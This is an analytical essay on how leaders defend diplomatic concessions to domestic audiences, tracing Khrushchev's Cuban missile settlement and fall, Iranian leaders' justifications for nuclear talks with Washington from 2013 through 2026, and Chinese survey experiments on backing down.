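Khrushchev had promised the Kennedys secrecy, and he probably also kept quiet because the Jupiters were still in Turkey. If he had boasted about the deal, Kennedy might have felt obliged to leave them there. By the time they were gone, the public story was well established. The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis* calls his silence surprising and points out that, as a result, nobody connected the Soviet retreat with the removal of the Jupiters.

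The secret term would also have undermined his justification. If he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, it was hard to explain why he had asked the Americans to remove their missiles from Turkey in exchange. Castro saw this at once when he learned of the trade in the spring of 1963, from a document Khrushchev accidentally read to him. He recalled thinking that the missiles in Turkey had nothing to do with defending Cuba, and that a leader concerned with Cuba's safety would have asked the Americans to end their embargo and give up their naval base on the island.

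Dobrynin's cables went to Moscow, so the Presidium's members probably knew what the Kennedys had offered. Keeping the offer secret therefore hurt Khrushchev less with these few men, who could start a move against him, than with the wider party, the armed forces and foreign communists.

### Why Kennedy wanted secrecy

Kennedy had a domestic audience too, and congressional elections were nine days away when Khrushchev backed down. Robert Kennedy first explained why the missile trade had to be secret by pointing to NATO, which had formally decided to put the missiles in Turkey. He said an American president who traded them away on his own would tear the alliance apart.

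His second explanation was more personal. On October 30 he handed back a letter in which Khrushchev had put the agreement in writing, saying that if such a letter ever came out, it "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future." Dobrynin, who reported the exchange in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), agreed to take the letter back because he thought refusing would only weaken the oral promise.

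Kennedy misled people about the settlement. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes his calls to former presidents Dwight Eisenhower, Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. He told Truman that he had rejected the Turkish demand. His advisers kept up the denial for more than 25 years, until McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, admitted the deal in a 1988 book.

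According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, the president told officials not to boast of a victory, so as not to humiliate Khrushchev. The memoir is not wholly reliable on how the crisis ended, because its editor, the former Kennedy aide Theodore Sorensen, removed the passages about the missile trade before publication. Despite any such instruction, two journalists close to the president soon claimed the victory on his behalf.

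In December 1962 Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett published an inside account of the crisis in *The Saturday Evening Post*. It made famous the remark by Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had blinked. Alsop and Bartlett also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having wanted "a Munich", a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938, because he had favoured trading bases. The National Security Archive cites evidence that Kennedy edited a draft and wrote in the Munich line himself, although he had made much the same bargain that Stevenson proposed.

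The article protected Kennedy from American hawks but made Khrushchev's position harder to defend. Khrushchev was telling his country that both sides had compromised, while in the best-known American account only the Soviet Union had backed down.

### Attacks from Havana and Beijing

Khrushchev did not consult Castro before announcing the withdrawal. Castro was furious, issued five demands of his own and refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba. Thirty years later he recalled "a great indignation" among Cubans, who felt that the Soviets had used them as "some type of game token". The Cuban government's public disagreement hurt Khrushchev's case at home, because he claimed to have acted for Cuba.

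Khrushchev tried to repair the damage with something close to a side payment. In January 1963 he wrote to Castro, promising Soviet help in making Cuba a model for Latin America and inviting him to Moscow to discuss it. But the quarrel outlasted Khrushchev's time in power. The Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 5* (1995) describes a secret 12-hour speech on relations with Moscow that Castro gave to his party's Central Committee in 1968.

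China's leaders, already competing with Moscow for leadership of the communist world, used the crisis against Khrushchev. They and their Albanian allies accused him of retreating in the face of an American threat. In 1963 Beijing broadened the charge, accusing him of adventurism for sending the missiles as well as capitulation for withdrawing them.

In his December 1962 speech, Khrushchev answered the Chinese leader Mao Zedong, who liked to call American imperialism a paper tiger. Khrushchev said this tiger "has nuclear teeth", according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. In public he attacked the Albanians by name and referred to the Chinese only as the men behind them. He defended withdrawing the missiles from Cuba as common sense, but his opponents abroad were supplying arguments that any rival in Moscow could use against him.

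### The removal of October 1964

The Presidium members who wanted to remove Khrushchev had discussed it privately for months. *Октябрьский (1964 г.) пленум и судьба страны* (2014), an essay by the Russian journalist Leonid Mlechin on the Central Committee meeting that removed him, describes how they went about it. On October 12, 1964, they met without Khrushchev while he was on holiday by the Black Sea. They withdrew his memorandum on reorganising agriculture, calling it confused, and used the questions it raised as a pretext for summoning him back to Moscow.

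The plotters had reason to be afraid. Khrushchev had defeated a similar attempt in 1957 by calling in the Central Committee, whose members he lobbied as they arrived. This time the head of the KGB, the secret police, sided with the plotters and replaced Khrushchev's bodyguards. When Khrushchev arrived on October 13, his colleagues attacked him one after another and demanded that he resign. He gave in the next morning.

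That evening Suslov spoke to the Central Committee for two hours. He listed Khrushchev's mistakes, especially in agriculture, and condemned his constant reorganisations and his "haste and lack of seriousness" in foreign affairs. Nobody asked to speak, and the members voted unanimously to remove Khrushchev. They let him retire on a pension.

### What the Polyansky report says

A harsher indictment is known as the Polyansky report, after Dmitry Polyansky, a younger Presidium member whose career Khrushchev had promoted. The report blames Khrushchev for insisting on sending missiles to Cuba and so bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war. It says the Soviet Union had to accept American terms, including humiliating inspections of its ships, and that the affair damaged Soviet prestige while raising that of the United States. It also criticizes his ultimatums over Berlin, where from 1958 he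 had repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave and then let his deadlines pass.

Polyansky probably never read this report to the plenum. NZPA-Reuter reported from Moscow at the time that both he and Suslov had spoken there, but Mlechin says only Suslov presented the case against Khrushchev. Mlechin's essay gives no references, but his version fits the plotters' aims better. They had pressed Khrushchev to resign so that the plenum would pass without a debate, and a long attack on policies that many of them had supported could easily have started one. Polyansky seems to have spoken at the smaller Presidium meeting instead. Time's *A Hard Day's Night* describes him denouncing Khrushchev's record on agriculture there, and Reuters' informants may have confused the two meetings.

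After the vote, party officials circulated a 40-page dossier with 29 charges against Khrushchev. One of the main charges, as listed by NZPA-Reuter, accused him of errors over Cuba and in the Suez crisis of 1956. Party speakers were reportedly criticising him for putting missiles in Cuba at all, which is a complaint about the original gamble rather than the concession that ended the crisis.

The Polyansky report criticizes Khrushchev both for sending the missiles, a complaint that would appeal to people who feared war, and for withdrawing them, which would appeal to hawks. This resembles Kertzer and Brutger's distinction between the penalty for making a threat and the penalty for backing down from it. If the plotters objected mainly to the risk Khrushchev took in sending the missiles, they minded the withdrawal less.

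### Cuba beside the other charges

Most of the dossier is about other matters. It accuses Khrushchev of causing a crisis in agriculture, disorganising the economy by decentralising it and then reversing course, neglecting heavy industry and turning a serious dispute with China into a personal feud with Mao. It also accuses him of favouring relatives. He had sent his son-in-law, the newspaper editor Alexei Adzhubei, to West Germany without consulting the Presidium. It complains too that he built five-storey apartment blocks when taller ones would have been more economical.

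Many of Khrushchev's colleagues also had jobs to protect. In 1961 he had introduced party rules that required a quarter of the Central Committee, a third of each regional committee and half of each district committee to be replaced at every election. In late 1962 he split the party's local organisations into separate branches for industry and agriculture. In September 1964 he complained again that there were too many old men at the top, and told the Presidium to start choosing people for the next party congress. Mlechin thinks officials hated Khrushchev for the turnover rules and preferred Brezhnev because he let them keep their posts.

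American officials hardly mentioned Cuba in explaining the coup. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), two days after the coup John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave President Lyndon Johnson three possible causes: Khrushchev's erratic statements, military resistance to his spending on consumer goods, and Moscow's loss of control over other communist parties. The next day, McCone said the consumer-goods policy had "undoubtedly" been the last straw.

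The agency's analysts were more careful. CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene*, a memorandum of December 31, 1964, says that the reasons for Khrushchev's fall were "still far from clear". It gives most weight to the explanation that Boris Ponomarev, a senior Soviet official, gave visiting Austrian communists. He cited the quarrel with China, the failure in agriculture that led to record foreign grain purchases in 1963, and Khrushchev's nepotism and personality cult. The analysts' best guess was that Khrushchev's plans for another meeting on agriculture in November 1964 had united his opponents, and that the clearest issue was his personal power. They did not list Cuba among the reasons.

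The CIA analysts had no access to the Polyansky report, and Soviet officials did not want to discuss a humiliation with foreigners, so the analysts' silence on Cuba is weaker evidence than it seems. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on Soviet archives and quotes the report's attack on the Cuban venture. William Taubman's biography *Khrushchev* (2003) treats Cuba as one of several failures, at home and abroad, that had left him weak and isolated by 1964. Both books give the crisis a larger part in his fall than the CIA did, but neither makes it the sole cause.

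### Why the concession alone is a poor explanation

Khrushchev fell two years after the crisis, which counts against Cuba as the main cause. The gap is not decisive, because plotters in a one-party state need time to find allies, and these plotters needed the KGB. But Khrushchev's power did not collapse after the crisis. In late 1962, within weeks of retreating over Cuba, he imposed a deeply unpopular reform, the division of the party, which the CIA concluded he had "railroaded" through against considerable opposition at the top.

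Brezhnev, Suslov and Kosygin had also approved the basic bargain in October 1962. They may have done so reluctantly, since contradicting Khrushchev was risky, but they do not look like hardliners who had opposed the concession and waited two years to punish it. They did not change course once in power. *Mr K. Threatened To Resign Earlier* (The Press, 1964) reported that the new leaders had promised to continue peaceful coexistence with the West and objected only to Khrushchev's methods and style.

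The same men would probably have moved against Khrushchev even without the Cuban missile crisis, because the threat to their jobs and the failures in agriculture would have remained. It is hard to see why they would have taken that risk over Cuba alone. The crisis did strengthen their case, because it was the most dangerous example of his habit of gambling and had given the Chinese a charge that embarrassed the whole party.

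Rivals can thus use a concession against a leader they want gone for other reasons, even if they accepted it at the time. Khrushchev was especially vulnerable to this. The Polyansky report could describe the settlement as a surrender to American terms, and he could not fully answer it before the Central Committee without revealing the Jupiter deal.

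## How have Iran's leaders defended concessions to Washington since 2013?

Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader from 1989 until his death in 2026, began justifying concessions before his diplomats had agreed to anything. On September 17, 2013, he told commanders of the Revolutionary Guards that he was not against proper diplomacy and believed in "heroic flexibility". *Khamenei on Diplomacy*, a summary from the United States Institute of Peace, notes that he did not say whether he meant the nuclear negotiations. Many people in Iran and abroad still took the speech as permission for the negotiations, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Supreme Leader Putting 'Heroic Flexibility' Aside*.

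The United States and five other powers wanted Iran to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or for bombs. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil income. In June 2013 Iranians elected as president Hassan Rouhani, a cleric and former nuclear negotiator who promised to settle the dispute. But he and his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, could concede nothing important without Khamenei's consent.

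### What "heroic flexibility" meant

Khamenei compared diplomacy to wrestling, a sport Iranians love. He said a wrestler sometimes gives way for technical reasons but must remember who the opponent is. The comparison presented concessions as a tactic for winning against the United States, which would remain the enemy afterwards. A Revolutionary Guard commander could therefore accept a nuclear compromise without changing his mind about America.

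The phrase was much older than the dispute. Around 1970, as a young cleric, Khamenei translated an Arabic book about Hasan ibn Ali, the second imam of Shia Islam. The subtitle of the Persian edition described Hasan's peace treaty as history's most glorious example of heroic flexibility. Under the treaty, Hasan gave up leadership of the Muslim world in 661 to a stronger rival, Mu'awiya, and some of his own followers objected. Shia Muslims regard the imams as infallible, so the treaty is a precedent for conceding to an enemy without dishonour. Hardliners usually prefer the example of Hasan's brother Husayn, who refused to submit and died in battle at Karbala.

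Khamenei had good reason to start with the Guards, who had the means and a motive to obstruct a deal. Mahdavi (2014), in *"Worried" or "Valiant"?*, describes a letter that senior Guard figures sent in 1999 to a reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, asking how long they must be patient while student protests threatened the regime. The Guards had also profited from Iran's isolation by taking over much of the business of foreign companies that sanctions drove out. Tabatabai, in *Reading the Nuclear Politics in Tehran*, expected them to face serious competition once those companies returned. In the same speech, Khamenei told the commanders that they did not need to act as guards in politics, a day after Rouhani had given them a similar warning.

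The Guards accepted diplomacy in principle but objected to how far Rouhani took it. On September 27 he spoke to President Barack Obama by phone, the first direct contact between the two countries' presidents since the 1979 revolution. The Guards' commander, Mohammad Ali Jafari, praised Rouhani's firmness in New York but said he should have refused the call. A few days later Khamenei said he supported the government's diplomacy but that some of what happened on the trip was not appropriate.

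On November 20, with negotiators meeting in Geneva, Khamenei complained to commanders of the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards, that some people had taken "heroic flexibility" to mean abandoning the regime's goals. He said it meant "an artful maneuvering to achieve the desired [goal]," according to FDD's *Ali Khamenei's Defiant Diatribe* (2013), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. He insulted Israel's leaders, mocked the American government shutdown and ruled out a single step back from the nation's nuclear rights, but he also said he supported the negotiations.

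FDD thought the speech was a bad sign for a deal, but Iran signed an interim agreement four days later. The speech seems to have reflected what the Basij wanted to hear more than what Khamenei would refuse. Tabatabai thinks Americans often made this mistake, reading virtually every statement Khamenei made on the talks as an attempt to wreck them. She considers most of his interventions fairly moderate.

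### How Khamenei kept his distance

Khamenei usually said that he trusted Iran's negotiators but not the United States. Tabatabai argues that Khamenei was positioning himself to gain whether the talks succeeded or failed. In private, he was closely involved and had a direct channel to the negotiating team. He also set limits on what the team could concede, occasionally in public, as when he ruled on inspections of military sites and interviews with nuclear scientists.

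Sometimes Khamenei endorsed the negotiators warmly while the Revolutionary Guards did so cautiously, and the next time they swapped roles. Both could later claim to have supported a success or doubted a failure.

Khamenei needed the negotiators to get sanctions lifted but did not want their success to destroy his most loyal supporters, according to Mahdavi, a former member of an Iranian reformist party. He therefore did not silence opponents of the talks, who had defended him in 2009 when huge crowds protested the official result of a presidential election. Many of Rouhani's allies had joined those protests or stayed quiet. Khamenei called the negotiators children of the revolution but repeatedly predicted that their talks would achieve little. After the 2013 election, he told one defeated candidate, the hardline nuclear negotiator Saeed Jalili, to preserve the four million people who had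 voted for him.

### The "worried" movement and the 2015 agreement

The interim deal of November 24, 2013, gave Iran some of its frozen money in exchange for limits on enrichment. Opponents said the government was squandering Iran's nuclear achievements. They held conferences around the country under the title "Worry" and became known as "the worried". When hostile members of parliament summoned Zarif in May 2014, he told them that Iranians were a valiant nation, not a worried one, according to Mahdavi.

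Some of the worried objected to any concession, or to any dealings with the United States. Others were thinking about the 2016 elections for parliament and the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects the Supreme Leader. According to Mahdavi, the worried feared that an economic recovery after sanctions would almost guarantee victory for Rouhani's side. No justification was likely to win these people over, because they were afraid the agreement would succeed.

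In April 2015, in Lausanne, Switzerland, the negotiators agreed on the outline of a final deal, and each government described it to suit its domestic audience. In its fact sheet, the United States stressed that Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds, and said that sanctions relief would follow once inspectors had verified Iran's steps. In its summary, Iran stressed that no nuclear site would close and that sanctions would end as soon as the final agreement took effect.

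Zarif complained about the American version of the outline within hours, but his opponents could now quote it as proof that he had surrendered. A week later Khamenei said he was neither for nor against the outline, since nothing was binding yet, and demanded that all sanctions end on the day of a final deal. Khrushchev had the same problem in 1962, when he was presenting a settlement to his own country as a compromise and American journalists described it as a defeat.

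The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, came on July 14. Among other things, Iran agreed to reduce its stockpile of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and to replace the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Crowds celebrated in the streets. But vigilantes gathered at Tehran airport and threatened to lynch Zarif on his return, according to Iran International (2026), a London-based Persian-language broadcaster hostile to the Islamic Republic. Khamenei protected Zarif and his team by praising their service to the nation and Islam.

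Parliament had caused the negotiators more trouble than any other institution. Its members regularly summoned Zarif and impeached other ministers to weaken Rouhani, but Tabatabai found that they never tried to stop the talks. On October 13 they voted 161 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a bill allowing the government to carry out the agreement. Khamenei then gave his own approval in a letter that set nine conditions.

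Domestic acceptance therefore depended on Khamenei's decision well before parliament voted. That decision may have had little to do with the comparisons to imams and wrestlers in his speeches. In the year to March 2013, inflation reached 44 percent and the economy shrank by 5.4 percent, a combination Mahdavi calls unique in the republic's history. American and Iranian officials had also begun meeting secretly in Oman before Rouhani was elected. Khamenei's speeches probably did more to keep the Guards and the Basij from opposing the agreement than to bring Iran into negotiations. A large majority of Iranians already wanted a negotiated settlement, according to Tabatabai, so they needed less persuading.

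### What the American withdrawal did to advocates of a deal

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and began restoring sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Rouhani and Zarif had told Iranians that concessions would bring relief. Opponents who had said the United States would cheat could now say they had been right.

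Khamenei joined the critics. According to the Washington Institute, he repeatedly accused Rouhani and Zarif of letting the Americans fool them, and argued that Iran should not have negotiated with Obama's government at all. He had approved the agreement and supervised the talks, but his years of public scepticism made it easier to blame the two men.

Rouhani still tried to make another deal in autumn 2019, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, nearly brokered a compromise that reportedly included lifting all American sanctions imposed since 2017. Rouhani told his cabinet that the plan was based on Iran's principles. A few hours later Khamenei told Revolutionary Guard commanders that Europe's attempt to arrange a meeting between Rouhani and Trump was part of an American plot to create a "symbolic image of an Iranian surrender." The Washington Institute is not certain that Khamenei ordered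 Iran's refusal of the deal, though he had blocked an earlier nuclear bargain in 2009.

By then Iran had started to exceed the agreement's limits on its stockpile and level of enrichment. Khamenei ordered the atomic energy agency to keep reducing compliance until it got results. He argued that resistance would improve Iran's position and that people who wanted talks soon were asking it to bargain from weakness.

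Parliament turned this policy into law. In early 2020, after clerics and jurists disqualified many reformist candidates, hardliners won control of parliament. Late that November, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Within days, parliament passed a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and end some international inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly. Rouhani's government opposed the law, and Rouhani later blamed the law for preventing a return to the nuclear agreement in 2021.

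The United States had already left the agreement when the law passed, and Khamenei, who could have stopped the law, told the government to carry it out. Both facts count against treating the law as involuntary defection, in which domestic actors stop a leader from keeping an agreement, although Rouhani's complaint makes it sound like that. In 2015 Tabatabai predicted that parliament would probably not obstruct the agreement unless the foreign powers appeared to break their side of it, which is roughly what happened.

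### Imam Hasan returns in 2025

In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Khamenei called negotiating with the United States unwise and dishonourable. By April his officials were holding indirect talks with the Americans through Oman. He defended the change by citing Imam Hasan's peace with Mu'awiya, the precedent behind heroic flexibility. He said that some people had complained when Hasan made that peace, but that it was temporary.

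Iran International's *Iranian hardliners, officials fall in line behind Khamenei's shift on US talks* reports that the establishment quickly took up the argument. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called the refusal in February and the talks in April two sides of one battlefield, and said Khamenei had humiliated Trump by forcing new conditions on him. A Friday prayer leader in Tehran said the negotiations had begun from "a position of dignity and power." Some hardliners still complained that the talks weakened Iran, and Khamenei warned against careless talk and needless protests.

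Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before the next round of talks with Washington was due. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. The war lasted 12 days. Iranians who favoured talks already had to explain why Washington would keep a new agreement after abandoning the last one. After the war, they also had to explain why Iran should negotiate with a government that had bombed it between rounds of talks.

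### The war of 2026 and a leader in hiding

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed Ali Khamenei in the opening minutes. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. The strike that killed his father reportedly injured him too, and he has stayed out of public view and communicated through written messages.

After five weeks of war, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. Iran's Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior political and military officials, approved it with 12 of its 13 members in favour, including senior Guards figures. Observers widely believe the one opponent was Jalili, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's leaders show a united front over the war* (2026). He is the most prominent figure in the Paydari Front, an ultra-hardline party that rejects negotiations with Washington.

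The main advocates of talks were President Masoud Pezeshkian, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the chief negotiator and speaker of parliament. Ghalibaf was an unlikely advocate because he had signed the Guards' letter to Khatami in 1999 and spoken against nuclear compromise as a presidential candidate in 2013.

Iran's leaders signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States digitally on June 15. It was meant to end the war, allow 60 days for talks on a wider agreement, and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed. Iran International reports that some members of the Revolutionary Guards considered the freeze on enrichment levels and the return of inspectors to damaged nuclear sites unacceptable. The text had not been published when the argument over it began, so Iranians were judging rival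 descriptions of it, much as they had after the 2015 Lausanne talks.

The negotiators presented the concession as a continuation of the war. Ghalibaf called the memorandum "a major step toward final victory" and told business leaders they must now take over the trench held by the soldiers. When a state television presenter wished that Tehran airport had been closed to keep the negotiators from leaving, Ghalibaf replied that closing it would have led to more bloodshed in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah. Pezeshkian made a more modest case, saying the memorandum would test whether the Americans meant to respect Iran's rights.

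Esmail Qaani, who commands the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations, made a rare appearance on state television to praise the negotiators, saying that the same resistance united them with the men behind the missile launchers. According to an AFP report carried in eNCA's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026), the negotiators avoided being photographed with the American vice president, JD Vance, because a photograph could have helped their enemies at home.

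Mojtaba Khamenei's defence of the memorandum was much weaker. In a written message on June 18, he said he held "a different view in principle" but had approved it after Pezeshkian and the security council promised to protect the rights of Iran and its allies. He also warned that spreading pessimism among the people would serve the enemy, which many Iranians read as a rebuke to the deal's hardline critics.

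Both camps said Khamenei's message about the MoU supported them. Pezeshkian said it clarified everyone's responsibilities in the coming talks, and Ghalibaf said it strengthened his position. The hardline website Raja News told Pezeshkian that his duty was to obey, and the editor of a news agency close to the Guards said that officials who had gone ahead despite knowing the leader's view would bear the consequences. *Tehran divided over what Khamenei MoU message really meant* (Sinaiee, 2026) quotes one analyst who thought Khamenei wanted to reassure hardliners but had revealed how damaging the agreement was, since he felt he had to clear himself of blame before defending it.

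Some Iranians compared the message with the way Ruhollah Khomeini, the republic's founder, ended the war with Iraq in 1988. Khomeini said accepting the ceasefire was like drinking a chalice of poison, but took responsibility for the decision himself. Moderate commentators read Mojtaba's message more kindly, as a sign that he trusted an elected president to decide.

### Protests and talk of a coup

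The protests had started before the signing. On June 13 dozens of people demonstrated outside foreign ministry offices in Mashhad. Drop Site News' *Internal Debate Rages in Tehran Over Deal with Trump* reports that hundreds gathered outside the ministry in Tehran the night before the signing, some with placards demanding that the war resume. Some demonstrators chanted at Ghalibaf and Araghchi, "what about my Leader's blood?" Others demanded the two men's execution. Opponents also started a campaign under the slogan "We Do Not Accept".

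In parliament, the hardline member Mahmoud Nabavian warned that the memorandum would turn Iran into an American colony and that its terms on the Strait of Hormuz gave away one of the country's best weapons. Iran International notes that he and Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of *Kayhan*, had also been among the loudest opponents of the 2015 agreement. *Kayhan* had defended talks in 2025, when Ali Khamenei was alive and approved of them, but it called the memorandum surrender.

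The dispute over the deal reached the clergy and the religious gatherings that have long been the regime's most loyal base. In *Iran's Hard-Line Preachers Split Over Deal With Washington*, Pourostad describes hardline preachers dividing over the deal. RFE/RL's *Is The Deal With Washington Fracturing Iran's Elite Consensus?* cites an unauthorised statement from senior clerics and a censored prime-time broadcast as signs of deep divisions in the elite.

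State television, where the Paydari Front is influential, became a serious problem for the negotiators. On June 30 it cut off a live broadcast while Ghalibaf was discussing the talks. In July it stopped showing a speech by Pezeshkian seconds after he said that Ali Khamenei, before his death, had permitted renewed talks with the Americans. This was probably Pezeshkian's best justification for an audience of loyalists, and most of them did not hear him develop it. His office accused state television of censoring the president.

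Angry supporters of the regime confronted its leaders at Ali Khamenei's funeral in early July, though mourners welcomed Jalili. As Pezeshkian walked beside the coffin in Tehran, mourners around him chanted "death to the compromiser". Salem (2026) reports in *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* that a nearby crowd threw rocks at Araghchi, who had to flee.

Around the same time, members of the Paydari Front accused the negotiators of a "soft coup". *Iran's far-right accuses Pezeshkian, top diplomats of plotting 'soft coup'* (Katsman and Perets, 2026) reports that one Front member, Kamran Ghazanfari, claimed Ghalibaf had ignored three instructions from the Supreme Leader not to negotiate on nuclear matters. Ghazanfari dated the instructions to April 4, April 18 and early May, and also said the negotiators were raising the status of the security council at the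 expense of the leader and parliament. Mojtaba Khamenei did not appear in public to confirm or deny any of this.

### Did the hardliners wreck the accord?

Several analysts had expected the negotiations to survive this opposition. In June the historian Arash Azizi said the opposing factions lacked the institutional power to block the talks or even to shape their outcome much. Sanam Vakil of the research institute Chatham House saw a consensus in favour of trying negotiations, and thought hardliners were easier to silence in Iran than in the United States. *Iran hardliners rage over US deal* (Mojtahedi, 2026) quotes Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, who described the hardliners as loud but with a weak case.

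They were right that the hardliners could not prevent the signing or the first round of talks in Switzerland. But by the end of July the truce had collapsed. The two sides were exchanging strikes, Iran was pressing for control over ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and the American blockade was back. Iranian officials complained that they had not received the billions in frozen assets they expected under the deal.

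At that point the factions largely agreed on how to respond. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "there's no serious division" because both camps believed that Trump understood only force. But Jalili's supporters wanted total victory, while Ghalibaf and Pezeshkian hoped that military pressure would produce a better deal.

Hardliners may have helped bring down the accord, but they do not seem to have done so alone. Nabavian and others had attacked its terms on the strait, and Iran then took a hard line there. Yet Iranian leaders of every faction valued control of the strait as a means of pressure, so they might have taken the same line without any protests.

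### From August to December 2026

The negotiators' position at home did not get any easier after the failure. In late August, *Iran's regime is cracking from within* (Sameh, 2026), an opinion article in the Israeli outlet Ynet, described growing disillusionment among loyalists, who were angry that nobody had avenged Ali Khamenei. By early October the currency had fallen to a record low and prices were almost 90 percent higher than a year before. The blockade had severely reduced oil exports.

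Hardliners used the economy to attack the government. Sinaiee (2026) reports in *Officials trade blame as Iran's economy sinks deeper* that the member of parliament Nadergholi Ebrahimi said the war accounted for no more than a quarter of the recent price rises and threatened to seek the impeachment of economic ministers. Rouhani's opponents had also impeached ministers when they could not stop his nuclear talks. Another fall in the currency brought new attacks on Pezeshkian's government in early December.

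There was still no new agreement in the first week of December. In an interview released on December 6, Araghchi told the American commentator Tucker Carlson that war could erupt again at any moment, but that a settlement was possible if Trump's aim was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, according to Iran International's *Araghchi tells Tucker Carlson war could erupt 'at any moment'* (2026).

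The next day Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Mojtaba Khamenei had not permitted nuclear negotiations. AFP's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We do not have such an order." In exchange for reopening the strait, Iran was demanding its frozen assets, the removal of sanctions and an end to the blockade.

Eslami's statement seems to conflict with the June memorandum, which was supposed to lead to nuclear talks within 60 days. The statement gives some support to Ghazanfari's claim that the leader never wanted those talks. It could also be a bargaining position, or a way for officials to protect themselves after the accord failed.

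### Why the concession met more resistance in 2026

Both Supreme Leaders approved a concession while keeping some distance from it. But Ali Khamenei vouched for the negotiators in public, so anyone who called Zarif a traitor was contradicting him. Mojtaba Khamenei said he would have chosen differently, so opponents of the memorandum could claim to be defending him. Ali Khamenei also spoke in public several times a month and could correct people who misread him, as he did in November 2013. Mojtaba's silence left Raja News and Pezeshkian to argue over what a few written sentences meant.

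The war is another plausible explanation. In 2013 the Guards had to accept a compromise with an old enemy, but in 2026 they had to compromise with a government that had just killed their commander in chief. The slogans about the leader's blood are direct evidence that the killing mattered to the protesters. The attacks also made the nuclear concession look more dangerous. Some hardline supporters argued online that Iran's uranium stockpile was the only thing deterring a worse attack, and that the Americans would strike as soon as it was gone.

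The 2026 memorandum was harder to defend than the interim deal of 2013 because the government had less to show for its concessions. The 2013 deal released some of Iran's money and raised its exports within months, and Rouhani's supporters could point to both. The 2026 memorandum brought little visible benefit before it collapsed. Economic pressure explains why Iran's leaders wanted a deal in both periods, but it does not explain this difference. Inflation was about twice as high in 2026 as in 2013, which should have made relief more attractive.

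Distrust after 2018 must have made every later concession harder to defend, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In April 2025, most of the hardline establishment accepted indirect talks after Ali Khamenei invoked Imam Hasan, even though Iranians knew that Trump had abandoned the last agreement. This is the best evidence that an authoritative leader's word made a difference, but it is limited because Khamenei was not asking hardliners to accept a signed concession, and the Americans had not yet bombed Iran. The bombing in 2025, the war in 2026 and the change of leader all followed within a year of his speech, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the later anger.

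Even a weak endorsement was enough to get the memorandum signed, because the security council and senior Guards wanted it. Its weakness hurt Pezeshkian and Ghalibaf more afterwards, when the benefits failed to arrive and they had no public statement from the leader that the decision had been right. Ali Khamenei might not have protected them either. He had praised Rouhani's negotiators in 2015, but after the Americans withdrew, he said the negotiators had been fooled.

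## Which justifications make a concession acceptable at home?

Khrushchev defended his retreat from Cuba by saying he had saved the island, and Ali Khamenei defended talks with Washington by citing an imam's peace treaty. It is hard to know how much either argument helped, because their audiences were also reacting to threats, sanctions and rivalries at home. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers can describe the same concession to every group of respondents and change only how the leader explains or handles it.

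### Can Chinese leaders back down?

Many analysts believe public opinion pushes China's leaders to act aggressively in territorial disputes and makes it hard for them to retreat. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked for ways leaders could reduce this pressure. In 2015 they ran a survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared baseline approval of a leader who made concessions with approval of a leader who backed down in one of five ways.

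Four of the five justifications raised approval: pledging economic sanctions against Japan instead of force, invoking China's "peaceful identity", citing the harm a conflict would do to China's development, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. But when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks.

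Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain China's leaders, American efforts to raise the penalty for defiance could constrain them further. An American threat also hurts a conceding leader most among hawks, the people the leader most needs to win over.

A leader who withdraws under American threats could tell the public that he is accepting United Nations mediation. But Quek and Johnston compared each approach with the baseline, so their results do not show how well a good justification works when people also know about the threat. Most leaders under coercion face a public that does know, which is one reason for a coercer to make its threats in private.

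The successful justifications may have worked partly because they pointed to policies that many Chinese people already liked. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes an earlier survey on China's territorial disputes, in which 61 percent supported United Nations arbitration and 57 percent supported compromise through negotiation. Only 41 percent thought sending troops would be acceptable in a crisis over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus.

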